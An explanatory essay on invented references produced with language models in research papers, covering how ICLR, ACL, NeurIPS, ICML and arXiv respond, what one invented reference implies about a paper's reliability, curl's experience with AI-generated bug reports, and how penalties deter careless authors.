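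In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references and compared the share they couldn't trace with the share from before language models were widely used. They estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in papers in four large collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few.

### What the venues decided

For its 2026 conference, ICLR made authors responsible for any "substantial falsehood" that an AI system wrote for them. In November 2025 ICLR confirmed that this included invented references and that the organisers were desk-rejecting papers that contained them, whatever the reviewers thought. Software searched for each reference in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a title into English, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper.

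ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for all reasons combined, and gives no separate figure for invented references. GPTZero, which sells detection software, says that 50 of the 300 papers it scanned had invented references, and that some of those 50 had average ratings of 8 out of 10. For the following year's conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* says only that a substantial falsehood "might lead to desk rejection".

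During final checks in 2026, the computational linguistics conference ACL found invented references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. It rejected the papers after people confirmed that the references were invented. Authors can resubmit through the normal process.

NeurIPS was more hesitant. In January, Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026) that the conference had accepted papers with more than 100 invented references between them. In a statement quoted by Jessica, the NeurIPS board replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated". The handbook for the next conference (NeurIPS, 2026) calls invented citations a violation of its code of conduct. The penalties it lists for breaching a related code of ethics are discretionary and include revoking a publication.

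ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids knowingly inaccurate statements. Its grounds for desk rejection don't mention invented references, although the list is open-ended. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026 for a different offence. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that these papers came from 398 reviewers who had broken rules they had agreed to about using language models in their reviews.

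arXiv has the harshest penalty. In May 2026 Dietterich (2026), who chairs its computer science section, reminded authors that each of them is responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI system's output, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". According to 404 Media, his examples of such evidence were invented references and leftover comments from the AI system, such as an offer to revise a summary. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which authors must get a paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

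arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat softer practice to CERN Courier (2026). The peer-review condition depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three papers. All co-authors share responsibility if they consented to being listed, but arXiv wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands. Sigurðsson didn't say how many authors it had suspended. Moderators will consider appeals, Dietterich told Nature.

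### What one invented reference says about the rest

If the authors didn't check something this simple, Dietterich asked in comments to Nature, "what else are they not checking for?" This is the reasoning behind *falsus in uno*, applied to carelessness instead of lying. The invented reference is evidence of how the authors produced the parts that the reader hasn't checked.

How much it says depends on how often careful authors make the same mistake. Suppose that authors left 30% of papers unchecked, and that invented references appear in 40% of those and 2% of the rest (all three figures are made up). Of 1,000 papers, 120 unchecked ones and 14 checked ones then contain an invented reference. The chance that a paper with one is unchecked is

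120 / (120 + 14)

or about 90%, up from 30%. The other 180 unchecked papers contain no invented reference, so a clean reference list lowers the chance only to about 21%.

The more often careful authors make this error, the weaker the inference. Jessica describes a friend who gave a language model a list of correct references just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that didn't exist and listed the friend as one of its authors. The friend had been careless about the last step, but this is little reason to doubt experiments finished weeks earlier.

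Software can also eliminate invented references without improving the rest of the paper. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers. But authors still use them to cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. Zhao and colleagues think such misuse is more common than invention, and it is harder to detect.

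| | Unchecked papers with an invented reference | Checked papers with one | Chance that a paper with one is unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| Formatting tools corrupt careful authors' lists | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Only careless authors clean their lists with software | 10% | 2% | 68% |
| Everyone cleans their lists with software | 10% | 0.5% | 90% |

In the last case, an invented reference is as strong a sign as before, but only 30 of the 300 unchecked papers contain one, instead of 120. If careless authors used software to cut the share of their papers with an invented reference to 2%, the same as for careful authors, finding one would not help a reader tell whether the authors had checked the paper.

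An unchecked paper can also be right. Suppose half of the unchecked papers have a fatal flaw, compared with a fifth of the checked ones, and that an invented reference is evidence only of whether a paper was checked. Finding one then raises the estimated chance of a fatal flaw from 29% to 47%. A venue that rejected all 134 papers with an invented reference would reject about 71 that had no fatal flaw.

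Some evidence suggests that invented references go with other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that were invented was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. arXiv doesn't systematically audit reference lists, so the moderators presumably rejected many of these manuscripts for other reasons. But they may have noticed some of the invented references, and a rejected manuscript isn't necessarily wrong.

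### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, faced a similar problem with security reports. They used to pay a reward for each genuine vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, that is about 30 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability.

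Stenberg had announced in May that the project would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. That month, one report described a flaw in a function that, as a maintainer pointed out, didn't exist in the software. An invented function is a stronger reason for rejection than an invented reference, because it refutes the report as well as casting doubt on the person who sent it.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in unchecked reports. Banning everything found with AI would have been a mistake, because in autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the maintainers a list of possible problems found with AI tools, which Stenberg wrote had led to about 50 fixes. An invented function is a better reason to stop reading than the use of AI, because a competent person who had checked the report would have removed the function.

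### How people judge a set of arguments

One bad argument may also lead a reader to discount the good ones beside it. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (Kokotajlo, 2023) quotes tweets in which Ronny Fernandez suggested that people judge a claim by the average quality of the arguments for it, rather than by their total or the best one. If so, adding a weak argument to a strong one makes the case less persuasive. Fernandez then revised this, suggesting that people probably go by the worst argument unless they like the speaker, in which case they go by the best.

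Fernandez thought averaging was somewhat reasonable. A person who offers a terrible argument has shown poor judgement, so their best argument is more likely to have a hidden fault. Offering one may also mean they want to persuade you by any means available.

A bad argument is a reason to trust its source less, but it isn't evidence against the claim. Suppose a report gives two independent arguments. The first multiplies the odds of the conclusion by ten if its data are genuine, and the second is worthless. A reader who can verify the data should still multiply the odds by ten. A reader who has to take the data on trust might multiply them by only three, because the worthless argument makes the author look unreliable. Averaging the strengths of the two arguments roughly makes the second reader's correction, but it misleads the first reader.

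The same distinction applies to invented references, though the venues' rules don't make it. If Lean has checked a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, a bad reference list is no reason to doubt the theorem. An invented reference matters much more in a paper that reports an experiment nobody else can repeat, because the reader has to rely on the authors' care.

In a reply to Kokotajlo, the commenter riceissa proposed that people add up arguments but stop counting once the running total becomes too implausible. Someone who first hears an absurd argument for an idea may therefore never consider the good ones. For example, suppose three arguments score 5, 3 and −4, and the listener stops when the total falls below zero. The total ends at 4 in that order, but if the bad argument comes first, the listener stops at −4. If people averaged the scores instead, the order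 would make no difference, so an experiment that shuffled the arguments could help distinguish the two accounts.

Kokotajlo's own experience fits averaging better. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he listed his reasons from most to least important. They seized on the first dubious one, and if he couldn't persuade them on that point, they rejected the whole set. On riceissa's account, the strong reasons he had already given should still have counted. But riceissa also noted that people often comment on a weak point because they have something to say about it, and may silently accept the rest. Another commenter doubted that weak arguments put off people already convinced by a strong one. This is all anecdotal, and Kokotajlo himself asked whether the claim was true.

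### Deterrence against false accusations and lost work

The best argument for a strict rule may be that it affects what authors do before they submit. Jessica argues that a conference that tolerates accidentally invented references encourages authors to keep taking chances. Checking that a reference exists takes much less time than checking an experiment, and the author can do it once instead of leaving it to every reader.

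Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban widely enough. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that thousands of manuscripts a year could qualify for a ban and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few, authors may decide the risk is worth taking. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators.

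A severe penalty can deter people even if arXiv rarely imposes it. Suppose checking a reference list takes an hour, an unchecked paper has a 40% chance of containing an invented reference, and an author would give up 100 hours of work to avoid the ban. Checking is worthwhile if arXiv catches and punishes more than

1 / (0.4 × 100)

or 2.5% of papers with an invented reference. This works less well on paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, if they can keep finding new customers. It also encourages authors to check only the references. Sigurðsson expects detection tools to have a short useful life as users react to them.

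Enforcing the rule with software alone would produce many false accusations. After two rounds of automatic cleaning, Zhao and colleagues still couldn't match 1.54% of references, so they also searched Google Scholar. If unmatched references were spread evenly, a paper with 50 references would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. Human checks like ICLR's can clear most of these papers, but they take up some of the reviewer time the rule is meant to save. They also can't show whether a confirmed invention came from a formatting tool used at the last minute or from authors who had read nothing.

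The penalties would also fall more heavily on researchers with fewer publications. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than those of comparable papers. Some of these authors are probably careless newcomers producing papers in bulk, but others may be students without an experienced colleague to catch the mistake. A rejection that allows resubmission delays these students by months, while a ban also stops them from posting unrelated work that they may have checked properly.

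A venue could reject fewer sound papers if it responded to the first invented reference by checking more closely. It could choose ten references at random and ask the authors for the passage in each source that supports their claim. An author whose formatting tool added one false entry could answer quickly, while someone who had never opened the sources would have to start reading them. The check would also expose some real papers cited for claims they don't make, which a search for missing titles can't find. It would take the organisers longer than a desk rejection, and they would have to read the answers because authors could have an AI system find the passages.
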